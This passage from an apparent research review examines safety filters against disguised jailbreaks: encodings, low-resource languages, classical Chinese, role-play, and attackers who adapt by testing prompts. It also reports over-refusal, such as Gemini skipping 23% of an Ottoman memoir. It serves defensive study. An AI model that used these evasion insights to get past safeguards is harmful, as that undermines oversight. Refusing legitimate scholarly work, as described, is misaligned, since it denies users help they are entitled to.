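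The small gain is surprising, because three of the ten techniques hide the text in ways Llama Guard handles poorly. Llama Guard alone stopped 2.55% of the Base64 prompts, 4.84% of the Caesar prompts and 32.73% of the Zulu prompts. The full system stopped 98.74%, 84.91% and 76.33%, respectively. The improvement was smallest for Zulu, perhaps because translation is less exact than decoding.

The fine-tuned classifier must already have flagged most of these prompts without any decoding. The ten techniques are equally common in the test, so the overall rate is the average of ten separate rates. Even if the classifier had stopped every prompt from the other seven techniques, its average on these three would have been:

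(10 × 92.31 − 7 × 100) / 3 = 74%

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on 940 jailbreak prompts, about 94 for each technique, and labelled every one unsafe. The classifier may have learned to read the encodings from so few examples, but it more likely learned to recognise their form. Nothing in those examples discouraged it from treating Base64 or Zulu as a sign of harm.

The safe test prompts couldn't reveal this problem because they were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, which the researchers didn't encode, translate or put into templates. A classifier that blocked every Zulu prompt would still have the same estimated false-alarm rate of about 1%. Decoding could therefore be more useful to Zulu speakers than the ablation suggests, because it lets a classifier judge a prompt by its meaning.

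The training and test prompts also share templates, because the researchers split each technique's prompts at random and all ten techniques ended up in both sets. The paper doesn't mention keeping each underlying request in only one set. If each technique's prompts were split separately, about 37% of the test prompts had the same request in the training set under another disguise. The 94.05% is a fair estimate of performance against attackers who reuse these ten techniques. Estimating performance on a new template would require leaving whole templates out of training.

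### Training on harmless prompts in the same form

Ming and colleagues tested successive versions of the Sangfor filter on threats that those versions hadn't yet been trained on, which provides some evidence on new forms. For each new threat, they used other language models to write about 4,000 training examples. When the threat was a new disguise, half the examples were harmful requests and half were harmless requests in the same form, much as in HaloGuard's training.

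The table gives F1 scores for three disguises, measured on prompts from the company's customers. Between the second and third rows, the filter also learned three new categories of harmful content.

| Latest disguise learned | Classical Chinese | Role-play | Mathematical notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 72.68 | 84.13 | 57.95 |
| Classical Chinese | 96.65 | 86.82 | 57.40 |
| Role-play | 96.41 | 98.44 | 68.67 |
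| Mathematical notation | 96.24 | 97.87 | 97.00 |

Training the filter on classical Chinese barely improved its scores for the other two disguises. The filter remained weak against mathematical notation until it was trained on it. A developer using this method therefore has to find each new disguise before updating the filter, although the update then takes only 16 to 24 hours.

The role-play results also show why harmless examples matter in training. The original filter caught 97.38% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 66.87% of harmless ones. After training on both kinds, it caught 97.70% of the harmful prompts and blocked 1.71% of the harmless ones, so nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

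For classical Chinese, Ming and colleagues report only F1, so the balance between missed attacks and false alarms is unknown. On a separate set that reproduced a published attack, the filter's F1 rose from 74.84 to 93.96, which is better evidence of a general improvement. Qwen3Guard-8B, an open classifier without this training, scored 93.39 on the customer prompts but only 61.11 on the reproduced attack.

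The method depends on models that can write good examples. It failed twice on a threat that used a low-resource language, which the researchers attribute to the models that wrote the data being weak in such languages. Classical Chinese and Latin are easier, but many other old languages probably would not be.

A classifier trained on altered safe prompts can still wrongly flag many of them. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, trained a small Russian and English classifier on altered versions of both safe and harmful prompts, including text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The classifier wrongly flagged 1.6% of safe Russian prompts in their normal form and 26.2% of those in the wrong layout. Over several rounds of training, changes that helped it catch more altered harmful prompts often made it block more altered safe ones too.

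An early version of the classifier also depended on the exact substitutions in its training data. The wrong-layout test substituted a few letters differently from the training data, and the classifier missed 67.5% of harmful prompts. After the developers made the substitutions match and adjusted the training mixture, it missed 12.5%. The new mixture may explain part of the improvement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatched letters. A program that reverses the substitution before classification would avoid some of this dependence if it had the right rule.

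### Annotation patterns

An annotation pattern pairs an old text with modern notes, which might define old words, paraphrase difficult lines or describe the setting. In a disguised prompt, the notes can also help the target model interpret a request that the filter misses in the old text.

A detector for this pattern could split the prompt by language and style, then check whether the modern parts refer to the older ones. Note numbers, brackets after single words and alternating lines of text and paraphrase would be useful signs. Perplexity might help find the boundaries, since a model trained mostly on modern prose should assign lower perplexity to the notes than to the text they explain.

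No published study appears to have tested this proposed kind of detector. The Sangfor filter is the most similar system with published results, but Ming and colleagues tested it on requests rewritten in classical Chinese and don't report results for annotated texts.

The layout alone would be a poor reason to block a prompt, because ordinary scholarly editions have it too. The filter could instead use the layout to decide how to process each part. The safety classifier could read the modern notes directly, while a translator handled the older text. The classifier would also need to check the two together, because the harmful meaning might appear only when they are combined.

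A fair test would use harmful and harmless texts, each with and without notes. The harmless texts are necessary because a defence might look partly successful even if it blocks harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts encoded with one transformation, but it also blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain prompts with the same surrounding instructions and 45 with none.

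## What happens when the attacker knows the defence

Most published tests of these defences use attack prompts that were not adapted to the defence. But some users of a public chatbot respond to a refusal by changing the prompt and trying again. Some defences that stop fixed prompts do little against these users.

### Three kinds of attacker

Attackers differ in what they know about a defence and whether they can try prompts against it. The following scheme adapts one that Reš and colleagues set out for AlcaTRAz:

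- An unaware attacker uses prompts that work on the unprotected target model.
- An aware attacker knows that a defence exists, and perhaps what kind, but can't check whether a prompt will get past it.
- A testing attacker can send prompts to the defended system, see which succeed and adjust them.

Attackers who know about the defence and attackers who can test prompts against it are both adaptive. Reš and colleagues define their strongest attacker as one who knows the defence's exact rule, but an attacker who can test prompts may not need to know the rule.

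Anyone with an account on a public chatbot can test prompts to some extent. If the developer uses a publicly released classifier, attackers can also run their own copy of it, where the developer can't see or limit their attempts. Anyone can download HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the Russian and English classifier, for example.

Even so, its developers, Oblakov and colleagues, report no adaptive attacks on the released model, and they fixed all the text alterations in their tests in advance. Reš and colleagues also tested only attackers unaware of the defence and claim no robustness against adaptive ones. The attack that AlcaTRAz handled worst kept a median score of 8 out of 10, and it is the kind an adaptive attacker would most likely use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of detectors that read a model's internal signals, excludes adaptive attackers by design because it tests whether the detectors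 have problems even with published prompts.

Tests with fixed prompts are still useful because many real attackers copy prompts from one another. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that current filters can often block existing attacks, especially those designed without a filter in mind. It concluded that tests on unprotected models may overestimate how dangerous these attacks are. The same finding suggests that testing a filter only on existing attacks may overestimate how well it would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

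### Why knowledge of the defence helps

A pattern detector covers only forms that its developers have seen or anticipated, and an attacker can change the form while keeping the request. The target model must still be able to interpret the new form. This restricts encodings more than fluent prose, which can take countless forms.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes one of the few recent defences tested against an adaptive attack. Part of the system compares each prompt with a list of known jailbreaks. When the researchers reworded prompts to make them less similar to the list, more of them got past this comparison. The whole system's detection rate stayed high and even improved, perhaps because the rewording damaged features that another part of the system relied on. This result is encouraging, but the researchers targeted only the list, and an attacker who adjusted prompts against the whole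 system might do better.

A translation filter protects the target model only when the translation gives the classifier the same meaning that the target model will find in the original prompt. An attacker who does not know about the filter may by luck write a prompt whose translation loses that meaning, for example by using a metaphor that only the translator takes literally. An attacker who can test prompts against the filter can keep looking for one. A translator as capable as the target model should make fewer such errors, but it would probably be slower and more expensive.

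Paraphrasing avoids this gap because the target model answers the paraphrase. An attacker who can test prompts can still look for ones that work after paraphrasing. The backtranslation defence is harder for the attacker to control because it works from the target model's reply.

### The same attack with and without access

Wang and colleagues, who developed backtranslation, made the clearest comparison between attackers who are unaware of a defence and attackers who can test prompts against it. They used PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request. In one test, PAIR developed its prompts on the unprotected target model, and the researchers then tried the finished prompts on the defended system. In the other, PAIR could query the defended system while developing its prompts.

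The table gives the defence success rate in per cent for 50 requests, first when the attacker has no access to the defence and then when it does. The "No defence" column shows how often the unprotected model resisted PAIR.

| Target model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 8 | 76 → 2 | 80 → 4 | 94 → 56 |
| Llama-2-13B | 64 | 98 → 82 | 90 → 54 | 98 → 94 |
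| GPT-3.5 | 36 | 70 → 28 | 78 → 64 | 88 → 76 |

When attackers could test their prompts against the defence, paraphrase on Vicuna went from stopping most attacks to stopping almost none. On Llama 2, it stopped fewer attacks than the unprotected model did, although the difference was five requests and could be chance. Paraphrase still clearly helped only on GPT-3.5. Backtranslation remained 30 to 48 percentage points better than no defence on all three models.

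The difference between Vicuna and Llama 2 suggests that backtranslation depends heavily on the target model's safety training. Llama 2's developers trained it to refuse harmful requests, whereas Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it from Llama 2 without particular attention to safety. With access to the defence, PAIR got 19 more harmful answers through backtranslation on Vicuna but only two more on Llama 2. Safety training alone doesn't explain the result, because paraphrase lost 36 points on Llama 2. The training seems to have helped only when the model received a plain version of the request.

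Llama 2 also refuses many harmless requests, which may make backtranslation look better than it would on a more discriminating model. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter version, with no other safeguard in place, refused 50 of 100 harmless prompts on topics close to harmful ones. A model that refuses this readily will refuse many of the requests that backtranslation infers, whether or not they are harmful.

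These results from 2023 models are now mainly of historical interest. PAIR used Vicuna to write its prompts, so a current model would probably be a stronger attacker. PAIR is also a general attack that nobody adapted to backtranslation. Wang and colleagues didn't test attacks that have access to the defence and use the target model's internal probabilities, so even 94% is not a worst-case figure.

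### Safeguards against two informed attackers

Alotaibi and Ahmed's study is more recent, although its target models are also from 2023. They tested seven safeguards, separately and together, with 100 harmful requests. The main tests used two automated attackers that took account of each safeguard. One combined stock framing sentences and tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. The other was a language model that rewrote the request and tried only 24 candidates.

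The table gives attack success rates in per cent for five of the safeguards on Vicuna-7B. The fixed suffix is a gibberish string that the researchers reused without adjusting it to the defence. The likelihood filter is a kind of perplexity filter, and the probe checks the target model's activations for harmful content. The character-change defence works like SmoothLLM.

| Safeguard | Fixed suffix | Framing attacker | Rewriting attacker |
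|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 74 | 22 |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 72 | 24 |
| Probe | 29 | 73 | 21 |
| Character changes | 5 | 65 | 19 |
| Instruction to refuse harmful requests | 13 | 75 | 7 |
| Safety classifier | 0 | 3 | 19 |

The likelihood filter blocked every prompt with the fixed suffix but none of the framing attacker's fluent prompts. The probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in plain wording but none of the framing attacker's 300 prompts. Good results on familiar prompts did not predict how well either safeguard would work against an attacker who knew about it.

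The safety classifier, which has 8 billion parameters and checks both prompts and replies, did very well against the framing attacker but much worse against the rewriting attacker, even though the rewriting attacker tried far fewer prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the classifier recognised the combined framing sentences as a jailbreak attempt, whereas the rewritten requests looked harmless. If so, even a classifier meant to judge meaning may rely partly on wording.

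They point out that 81% of the rewriting attacker's attempts still failed against the classifier. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so the classifier seems to have added little protection. It may have helped somewhat more than these figures suggest if the attacks on it started from prompts already developed on the unprotected model, as they did in the main experiment.

A simple instruction to refuse harmful requests worked best against the rewriting attacker but did nothing against the framing attacker, so a developer who tested only one attacker could easily choose the wrong safeguard. The instruction also made the model refuse far more harmless prompts (39 of 100, compared with 8 without it).

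Another possible reading of the study's results is that some defences appear to make a model less safe because attacks on the defended model find better prompts. On Llama-2-7B, prompts developed against the character-change defence got harmful answers from the unprotected model for 42% of requests, compared with 15% for prompts developed on the unprotected model itself. Something similar may have happened when paraphrase did worse than no defence on Llama 2 in Wang and colleagues' tests.

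None of the seven safeguards translates prompts or infers requests from replies, so the study doesn't directly test those methods against current informed attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a broader re-evaluation, reports bypassing 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, which gives little reason for optimism about untested defences.

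### Why repeated attempts matter

A low attack success rate can still mean that a persistent attacker usually succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The attacker needs only 35 attempts for a better than even chance.

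If some requests are much easier than others, the average success rate doesn't determine how many requests succeed at least once over repeated attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a more realistic model, in which each harmful request has its own probability of success and attempts are independent only for a given request. The table applies this idea to three invented cases, all with an average first-attempt success rate of 2%, and shows the share of requests that succeed at least once.

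| Probability of success per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 3.9% for half of the requests, 0.1% for the others | 2% | 17% | 54% |
| 20% for one request in ten, zero for the others | 2% | 9% | 10% |

A single-attempt test can't distinguish these cases, although they present very different risks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes making several attempts at each request, estimating how the probabilities of success vary, and using that to predict success after many more attempts. It found that an attack that does worse than another on the first attempt can overtake it when both get many tries.

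Treating the attempts as independent is also a simplification. A fixed filter will usually give the same result for the same prompt, so the attacker has to vary the attempts. An attacker who tests prompts may learn from failures, which raises the probability of success over time.

Repeated attempts help an attacker less if they need many answers. *The Great Pretender* considers a stricter test in which every repeated attempt must succeed. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of two successes in a row is 0.04%. Getting 20 separate answers at 2% per attempt would take about 1,000 attempts on average, unless a disguise that worked for one question also worked for the others.

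### Refusals that reveal little

Attackers learn less from testing prompts if developers return the same refusal for every blocked prompt, as the backtranslation defence does. HaloGuard's policy categories and confidence scores are useful to a reviewer, but showing them to users would help an attacker see whether changing a prompt had brought it closer to being accepted.

A uniform refusal still reveals that the prompt failed. Backtranslation already used one when PAIR reduced the defence's success rate on Vicuna from 94% to 56%, so a uniform refusal is not enough by itself. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with more informative refusals, and the size of the benefit is unknown. Response times can also differ, since the backtranslation check takes longer than an immediate refusal. A stock refusal doesn't tell legitimate users what to clarify.

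### Limiting attempts and watching accounts

Limiting the number of attempts can help. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, cutting an attacker from 100 attempts to 10 lowers the probability of at least one success from 87% to 18%. The limit would have to be fairly strict, however, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's rewriting attacker needed a median of only 24 candidates per request for its results against the safety classifier.

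Attempts at one request are hard to count when each is worded differently, so a developer could instead count how often the filter flags each account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter flags 80% of an attacker's prompts and the developer suspends an account after five flags. The attacker would get about six prompts per account and need about 16 accounts to make 100 attempts. Identity checks would make those accounts harder to obtain.

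The same five-flag limit could suspend legitimate users. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of an ordinary user's prompts, that user reaches the limit after about 1,000 prompts. If it wrongly flags 10% of a classicist's Latin prompts, the classicist reaches the limit after about 50. Counting only flags from the previous week would protect most ordinary users but might not protect the classicist.

It is also unclear how much chatbot developers monitor accounts. *The Violation State* (2026) describes 30 separate ChatGPT sessions with repeated copyright violations. The researchers saw no warning to the account and no stricter treatment in later sessions. OpenAI may still monitor accounts over longer periods or treat more serious violations differently, but a developer's defence plan shouldn't rely on account monitoring unless someone has checked that it works.

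Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that scores each turn of a single conversation for harm, accumulates the scores and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. It raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak (12.1%) and in 523 of the 3,474 that did not (15.1%), so an alarm was no sign that a jailbreak would succeed. Some of the alarms in the second group may still have been correct, since some of those conversations may have been failed attacks.

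Pratap and colleagues predicted the poor result because each turn in a role-play jailbreak can look polite and harmless. An account monitor that relies on the same kind of score will miss the same attacks, however long it runs. Such a monitor is most useful against an attacker who fails obviously many times before succeeding.

### Updating the defence

Fast updates shorten the time a successful disguise stays useful. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

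Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on new prompts. The detector labelled these prompts itself, so people had to label only the first month's data. With false alarms held at 0.1%, weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining on human labels.

Self-labelling works when new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the detector to recognise most of them. The detector may label a completely new disguise "harmless", and training on that label would reinforce the mistake. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. The improvement is therefore good evidence that self-labelling can keep up with gradual changes in copied prompts, but weaker evidence that it can keep up with an attacker who tests prompts against the detector.

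The researchers developed a second method to find newer disguises. It separates a suspicious prompt's reusable framing from its request, puts known harmful questions into that framing and checks whether a model answers them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%. But the method found some new kinds of attack that the detector had missed, and the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts.

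Defenders may need only a few examples of a new attack to adapt to it. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested defences that were given a small number of successful jailbreaks, generated many similar ones and used them to adapt. Most of the defences improved when given more examples. Updating the Sangfor filter takes 16 to 24 hours, so a company can probably do this in practice. Someone still has to notice the first successful prompts, and a check on replies may catch some that an input filter missed.

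Developers can also look for weaknesses before real attackers do. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a classifier that keeps training on attacks from an automated attacker whose strategies also develop over time. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe texts across nine benchmarks, more than any other classifier tested. That figure doesn't show how many harmless prompts the classifier blocked, or how well it would do against a person using a strategy the automated attacker hadn't found.

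### Raising the cost of an attack

A defence that an attacker can eventually bypass may still prevent harm if most attackers give up first. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use this idea to estimate risk.

The developer pays testers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long they take to get each one. The testers keep their accounts even when their behaviour would normally get them banned, but the developer adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. The developer then compares the total time with estimates of how long people would be willing to spend. The final figure is the risk with the protected AI system minus the risk if the system did not exist.

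As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, and each has a 4% chance of causing serious harm with its help. If bypassing the safeguards takes no time, all 100 continue, and the expected number of harmful cases is four. If it takes a week and only 25 are willing to spend the time, the expected number falls to one. If 0.5 cases would have occurred without the AI system, the number it adds falls from 3.5 to 0.5. The safeguards prevent most of the added harm, even though all 100 people could have bypassed them with enough patience.

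This argument fails if one person finds a disguise that works for almost any request and shares it, because everyone else can then skip the week of work. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer therefore pays people to report such jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if their price falls to what a novice might spend. The developer also updates the target model and its classifiers every 24 hours, so a shared jailbreak may stop working before many people can use it.

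*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector that does 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. The easiest successful method determines how hard a detector is to evade, so a developer needs testers who know about the defence and try different approaches. Alotaibi and Ahmed's safety classifier would have seemed very hard to bypass if they had tested it with only the framing attacker.

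Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer, so their paper doesn't show that any real system makes attacks this much harder. Their argument also concerns novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A well-funded group could pay for weeks of testing and many accounts, and might consider the extra time minor.

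## False refusals of legitimate classical and literary requests

Most people who send a chatbot Latin, verse or an annotated text want help with the text itself. A translator wants a first draft, a student wants a difficult sentence explained, and an editor wants notes checked. Historians of medicine and warfare work with drug recipes and siege manuals, and poets and novelists write about crimes. These requests can resemble disguised harmful ones in language, form or subject, so a defence may block them too.

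### An Ottoman memoir with gaps

In *LLMs for Translation*, Tekgürler (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, to translate a memoir that Osman Agha completed in 1724. Osman Agha was an Ottoman whom the Austrians captured in war and held for 11 years. Gemini received the memoir in 755 pieces, each about a sentence long, and left 208 untranslated. On a second attempt it translated 34 of those, so 174 (23%) remained untranslated.

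Gemini's safety filter scores each prompt for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit content. Harassment was among the reasons for 130 of the 174 blocks, although Osman Agha was mostly recounting violence rather than threatening anyone. Tekgürler compares translation to quotation, where a person repeats words without endorsing them, but the filter apparently did not make this distinction.

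The subject matter seems to have caused more of the failures than the rarity of the language. When Tekgürler repeated the test with a German translation of the memoir, Gemini left 328 of 1,699 pieces (19%) untranslated. The small difference between the two versions may come from how they were divided, because a longer piece is more likely to contain something that triggers the filter.

Language did matter in at least one case. In all four categories, the filter blocked a sentence describing how Osman Agha's captors took him to a blacksmith's workshop and shackled him. The Ottoman word for a workshop means "brothel" in modern Turkish, and the filter probably classified the sentence as sexually explicit because it applied the modern meaning. With the adjustable safety settings off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge".

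Some of the 174 blocks may have resulted from deliberate policy. One passage described a fifteen-year-old in sexual terms, and Gemini refused it even with the settings off. But it also refused a test sentence in which a fifteen-year-old girl reported a sexual assault, which a court or a charity might well need to translate.

Gaps like these are easy to overlook because a program that translates a whole book may skip a blocked sentence without leaving any sign in the English that something is missing. The 23% figure comes from only one book and a model that Google has since replaced, but any automated translation pipeline could have the same problem.

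### How each defence can misjudge a text

Translating a text before classifying it can remove the signs that it is old. Suppose a medical historian submits a medieval surgeon's directions for a sleeping draught. A human reader would see from the obsolete measures and spelling that the text is centuries old. A fluent modern translation might read "mix these in wine and give it to him until he sleeps", which sounds like advice on drugging someone. A chapter on starving a besieged town could be misread in the same way.

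English wording may trigger a refusal. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. The paper suggests the refusals depended on particular English words rather than meaning. If safety classifiers behave similarly, translating a harmless text into English could introduce words that cause a false alarm. The other model tested, Gemini, refused nothing in either language, so developers can avoid the problem.

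The target language can also affect whether a model refuses a translation request. *MultiSlav* (2025) describes a model that translated an English sentence about an exploding apartment into Polish but blocked the same sentence when the target was Czech. The two older models in that test, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, gave empty replies to only 0.55% and 0.12% of translation requests, but the test sentences were mostly uncontroversial, unlike a war memoir. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study of harder material, in which two of five models often refused to translate criminal-law rulings, at rates that varied across four target languages.

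A perplexity filter may flag archaic prose simply because its language model was trained on little of it. The filter Yang and colleagues tested seems to have flagged many ordinary modern instructions, and it would probably do worse on Chaucer.

An annotation detector that checks only layout can't distinguish a scholarly edition from a disguised prompt. Presumably far more people paste in scholarly editions than disguised prompts, so most of the text it flags would be legitimate.

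Novelists have similar trouble with role-play detectors, because they often write a character such as a murderer by asking a model to speak as that character. Quotation can also cause refusals. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 received a sentence with an ordinary quoted remark and replied that it couldn't translate direct quotes or song lyrics because they might be under copyright. A poet who asked for a song translation would have got the same answer.

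Informal language, such as the slang and idiom common in the dialogue of novels and plays, may also trigger false refusals. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested requests to rewrite hateful sentences without the hate, a legitimate task that requires the model to read offensive text. Models refused far more often in Spanish than in Chinese. The refused sentences were about as long as the others, and the researchers think slang and idiom are more likely causes than length.

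### Why most alarms can be false

When harmful requests are rare, even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag legitimate ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests in classical languages, of which 100 are harmful. If a detector catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it would flag 2,088 requests, of which only 90 (4.3%) are harmful.

The table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate.

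| False-alarm rate | Harmful requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Total alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9,990 | 10,080 | 0.9% |
| 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 190 | 47% |

If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, nearly half of its alarms are correct. Catching more harmful requests would help much less. If it caught all 100 but still wrongly flagged 2% of harmless requests, only 4.8% of its alarms would be correct.

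The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the share of harmful requests that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. With p at 0.1%, most alarms are correct only if f is below about 0.09%. With p at 1%, 31% of alarms would be correct even with f at 2%. Nobody appears to have published the value of p for classical or literary requests, and it could rise quickly if a disguise became popular.

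### What tests of over-refusal have measured

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. The best-known test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts written to look dangerous, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A larger one, OR-Bench, has 80,000. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that OR-Bench's original program for detecting refusals works only in English, so the study had to add French and German phrases taken from models' actual refusals.

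Several recent studies report false-refusal rates for other prompts or languages:

- *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tested a new safety classifier on XSTest.
- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) sent harmless prompts to four open models in six languages.
- *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, in many languages.
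- *TukaBench* (2026) includes harmless prompts in English and six African languages.
- Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six commercial models about 400 books. Half had drawn formal complaints in American schools or libraries.

The table compares their results with the Ottoman memoir.

| Study | System and prompts | Harmless prompts refused or flagged |
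|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Six commercial models, questions about books | 0.07% |
| *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* | One classifier, XSTest | 4.0% |
| *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* | Four open models, six languages | 4.3–8.6% |
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | Llama, Armenian and Amharic | 4.7% and 25.0% |
| Tekgürler | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Ottoman memoir | 23% |
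| *TukaBench* | Several models, English and African languages | Often near 50% |

The rates vary so much mainly because the prompts differ. XSTest and similar sets contain only prompts that look dangerous, so their rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user gets a refusal. Test conditions also affect the rates. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, the four models refused 4.3–8.6% of harmless prompts when a cue suggested real use, but 7.8–12.0% when the prompt was described as part of an evaluation. A benchmark that looks like a test may therefore overstate the rate of false refusals.

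Yu and colleagues asked models to discuss named books, and only 30 of 40,800 replies were refusals. The published difference between challenged books and the comparison group implies that about 27 of those refusals concerned challenged books. The models also added warnings to replies about challenged books more often, by 8 to 15 percentage points. The low refusal rate is encouraging, but discussing a book is an easier task than translating or continuing a violent passage.

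Counting only outright refusals can miss other unhelpful replies. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that models refused some content describing historical events. It also notes that developers are moving from refusals to "safe-completions", summaries that often obscure details such as atrocities. Such a summary wouldn't count as a refusal but could be useless to a historian. In *TukaBench*, refusal rates for harmless prompts didn't clearly differ between English and African languages, but off-target replies were more common in the African languages.

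### What a classical test would contain

No published over-refusal benchmark appears to cover requests about classical texts, and none of the studies above measures how often filters block poets. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) studied how 22 creative writers reacted to refusals, but not how often they received them. *CSSBench* (2026) includes harmless Chinese prompts that look dangerous, but they are in everyday modern Chinese. Its instructions also discourage prompts asking for definitions or explanations, which are what a student of classical Chinese would usually want.

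The closest thing to a test of false refusals on classical requests is the set of 1,039 harmful and 898 harmless classical Chinese prompts that Ming and colleagues released for the Sangfor filter. The published harmless examples are present-day questions written in an old style, such as how to teach people to guard against forged documents. A filter could learn to pass such questions and still block a student's request for help with an ancient military treatise.

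The filter's F1 score on this set limits how many false alarms there can be. The number is highest if the filter caught every harmful prompt, so at the published F1 of 96.65%:

2 × 1,039 / (2 × 1,039 + false alarms) = 0.9665

false alarms = 72

After its training on classical Chinese, the filter wrongly flagged at most 72 of the 898 harmless prompts (8%), and possibly far fewer. This figure doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts include some that the deployed filter had already flagged by mistake.

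A better test would start with tasks scholars and writers actually bring to models, such as translating, explaining, annotating and modernising passages about medicine, war, crime and love, and writing new verse on the same subjects. Each passage would appear in the original language and in a plain modern version, so that testers could separate the effect of the language from that of the subject. Some prompts would include scholarly notes. Specialists would check the labels, and the test would count sentences the model left out as well as refusals.

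The test would also need about 3,000 harmless prompts, with no false alarms, to show that a filter's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. If a filter makes no mistakes on n harmless prompts, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 3/n. If it raised no false alarms on Ming and colleagues' 898 prompts, that would show only that the rate was below about 0.33%. Most of the 3,000 should be a random sample of ordinary requests, because hard prompts exaggerate the rate.

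### Training on matched pairs

A classifier is less likely to treat Latin or verse as a sign of harm if its training includes harmless examples in the same form. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives evidence for this from modern languages. An early version of the classifier was trained on translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. It learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm and classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty.

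The July 2026 release has both harmful and harmless examples in 46 languages. For each narrow type of harmful request, the developers wrote a harmless counterpart that keeps the subject and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. A request for help with arson, for example, might be paired with a question about how investigators recognise it. The counterparts cover nine kinds of legitimate purpose, including historical, legal, clinical and etymological ones. A second group of harmless prompts covers everyday subjects such as education and creative writing, because a classifier can also flag requests unrelated to any dangerous topic.

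The table gives the percentage of safe prompts that each version of the released model wrongly flagged.

| Language group | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 16.1 |
| European | 16.2 | 12.7 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| Arabic script | 22.9 | 17.8 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 60.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 52.6 |

The developers conclude that all the other groups do much worse than English, but their English rate of 4.3% comes from separate benchmarks. If all the rows in the table come from the same test, the smaller version's rates for Chinese, Japanese and Korean are almost the same as its rate for English, which suggests that the balanced training largely removed the bias against those scripts.

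The published averages support this reading. The smaller version's overall rate of 23.9% matches the average of the rows when each is weighted by its share of the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test set. Hindi is the only Indic language in that set and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one, so the two highest rates probably describe Hindi and Thai alone. Those rates still show that paired examples don't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. Even the lowest rate in the table, 12.7%, would be far too high for the classical requests in the invented example.

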